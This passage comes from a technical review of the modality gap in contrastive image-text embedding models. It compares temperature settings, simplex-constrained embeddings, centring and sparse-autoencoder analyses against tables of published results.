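| Learned temperature | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 74.6% | 13.0 | 26.3% |
| Fixed temperature | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 73.2% | 13.0 | 31.0% |
| Two added terms | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.46 | 70.3% | 23.6 | 36.4% |

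The added terms nearly double V-Measure but lower recall@1 by 4.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that retrieval does not suffer. The fixed temperature removes three quarters of the gap without improving V-Measure, so the better clusters may come from the closer pairs or the more even spread rather than from the smaller difference of means. When Grassucci and colleagues applied the COCO models to another image dataset, V-Measure was 16.7 with the learned temperature and 17.2 with the added terms, so most of the advantage disappeared.

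A separate test isolates the offset better, by shifting the embeddings of an already trained model for video, sound and text until the gap was zero. V-Measure, a clustering score, rose by 17.5 points, with little effect on retrieval. With a gap, an algorithm that clusters a mixed collection by distance can easily sort items by modality first, and searching such a collection has the same problem.

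The decomposition also contradicts Grassucci and colleagues' assumption, shared by Li and colleagues, that the gap is nearly the same vector for every pair. They support it by showing that the distance between matching embeddings hardly varies around its average of 1.15. But vectors of the same length can point in different directions. If every image differed from its caption by the same vector, the average image and average caption embeddings would also be 1.15 apart, but they are 0.47 apart. In this model, the common offset accounts for only a sixth of the squared distance between an image and its caption.

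### Embeddings that sum to one

In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (October 2026), Gupta, Reddy and colleagues replaced the sphere with a simplex, the set of vectors whose coordinates are non-negative and sum to one. They kept the pretrained encoders fixed and passed both modalities through one small trainable network, followed by a softmax that puts the output on the simplex. They compared two vectors by adding up the absolute differences between their coordinates. They tested the method on CLAP for sound and on FLAVA, another image-text model, but not on CLIP.

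They report that the distance between the modality averages fell by 97% to 99%. This number is misleading, because distances between such vectors can be tiny. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 coordinates, and images spread their total of one evenly over the first 512 while texts spread theirs over the other 512. The two modalities would have no coordinate in common, yet their averages would be only 0.06 apart. Gupta and colleagues therefore also divide the distance by the spread within each modality:

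| FLAVA with | COCO, distance of means | COCO, relative gap | COCO, NDCG@10 for text queries | Flickr30k, distance of means | Flickr30k, relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added network | 0.810 | 1.00 | 0.630 | 0.731 | 0.891 |
| Linear network | 0.647 | 0.732 | 0.711 | 0.543 | 0.598 |
| Linear network and softmax | 0.021 | 0.475 | 0.691 | 0.017 | 0.328 |
| Two-layer network | 0.411 | 0.438 | 0.688 | 0.246 | 0.277 |
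| Two-layer network and softmax | 0.012 | 0.239 | 0.686 | 0.022 | 0.324 |

By the relative measure, the gap shrinks but does not close, and on Flickr30k the softmax slightly widens it for the two-layer network. Retrieval improves over the original FLAVA, but the plain linear network performs best despite keeping a large gap. Additional training on the task explains the improvement better than the new geometry does.

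### One direction for the means, many for the rest

The difference of means is a single vector, which seems to conflict with Dhimoïla and colleagues' claim that many unimodal features together make up the gap.

Part of the conflict disappears because the strongest unimodal features in those dictionaries are near-copies of a single direction for each modality. The rest depends on what "gap" means. Sharma and Saxena found that images and texts remained distinguishable after full centring in 21 of 23 model-dataset pairs. The remaining variation had several dimensions in all 23.

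Dhimoïla and colleagues measured this remaining mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance by which one would have to move the image embeddings to make their distribution match that of the texts. They applied each treatment to reconstructed embeddings:

| Model | Original | Centred | Unimodal features deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.679 | 0.686 | 0.355 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.729 | 0.684 | 0.508 |
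| SigLIP | 0.940 | 0.669 | 0.533 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.901 | 0.767 | 0.649 |

By this measure, centring does not help the smaller CLIP model but considerably helps SigLIP, whose image and text means are further apart. Even two finite samples from the same distribution would not score zero, so the values are not distances from a perfect match. Still, deleting unimodal features reduces the mismatch much more than centring does. A model can therefore have many unimodal features even if its image and text means differ along only one dimension, provided that most of those features represent the mismatch that remains after centring.

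That mismatch need not be information about modality. Sharma and Saxena found that, after centring, some directions hardly distinguish images from texts but affect classification and retrieval far more than random directions do. They resemble the unimodal features that Papadimitriou and colleagues found whose directions barely separate the modalities and so contribute little to the difference between the image and text means.

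Methods that train on text and then run on images differ in how much of the mismatch they correct. *TextME* (2026) subtracts each modality's average and treats the results as interchangeable. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) also matches the spread of each coordinate, and adds noise during training because a gap remains. Neither correction can align concepts that point in different directions in the two modalities.

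### Dictionaries without a gap

Training a standard SAE on centred embeddings would show how many unimodal features depend on the difference of means. A non-exhaustive literature search found no such dictionary, and none for a model trained without a gap. The SAE of Yan and colleagues subtracts the same offset from images and texts, so the difference between their means remains. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries trained on images alone or on texts alone. The text dictionaries transferred better to images than the image dictionaries did to texts, but this does not test the effect of the gap. Kaushik and colleagues come closest by learning two offsets, but they always used them together with the group-sparse loss.

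If the dictionary splits concepts because it has to represent a constant offset, most concepts should become bimodal after centring. If the same concept has different directions in images and texts, as Lee and colleagues argue, many features should stay unimodal. The three COCO models of Grassucci and colleagues would allow a second test, because they differ in both the gap and the remaining distance within pairs. The gap is three quarters smaller with the fixed temperature than with the learned one, but the remaining squared distance is only a third smaller, so a sharp drop in unimodal features between those two models would suggest that the offset causes the split.
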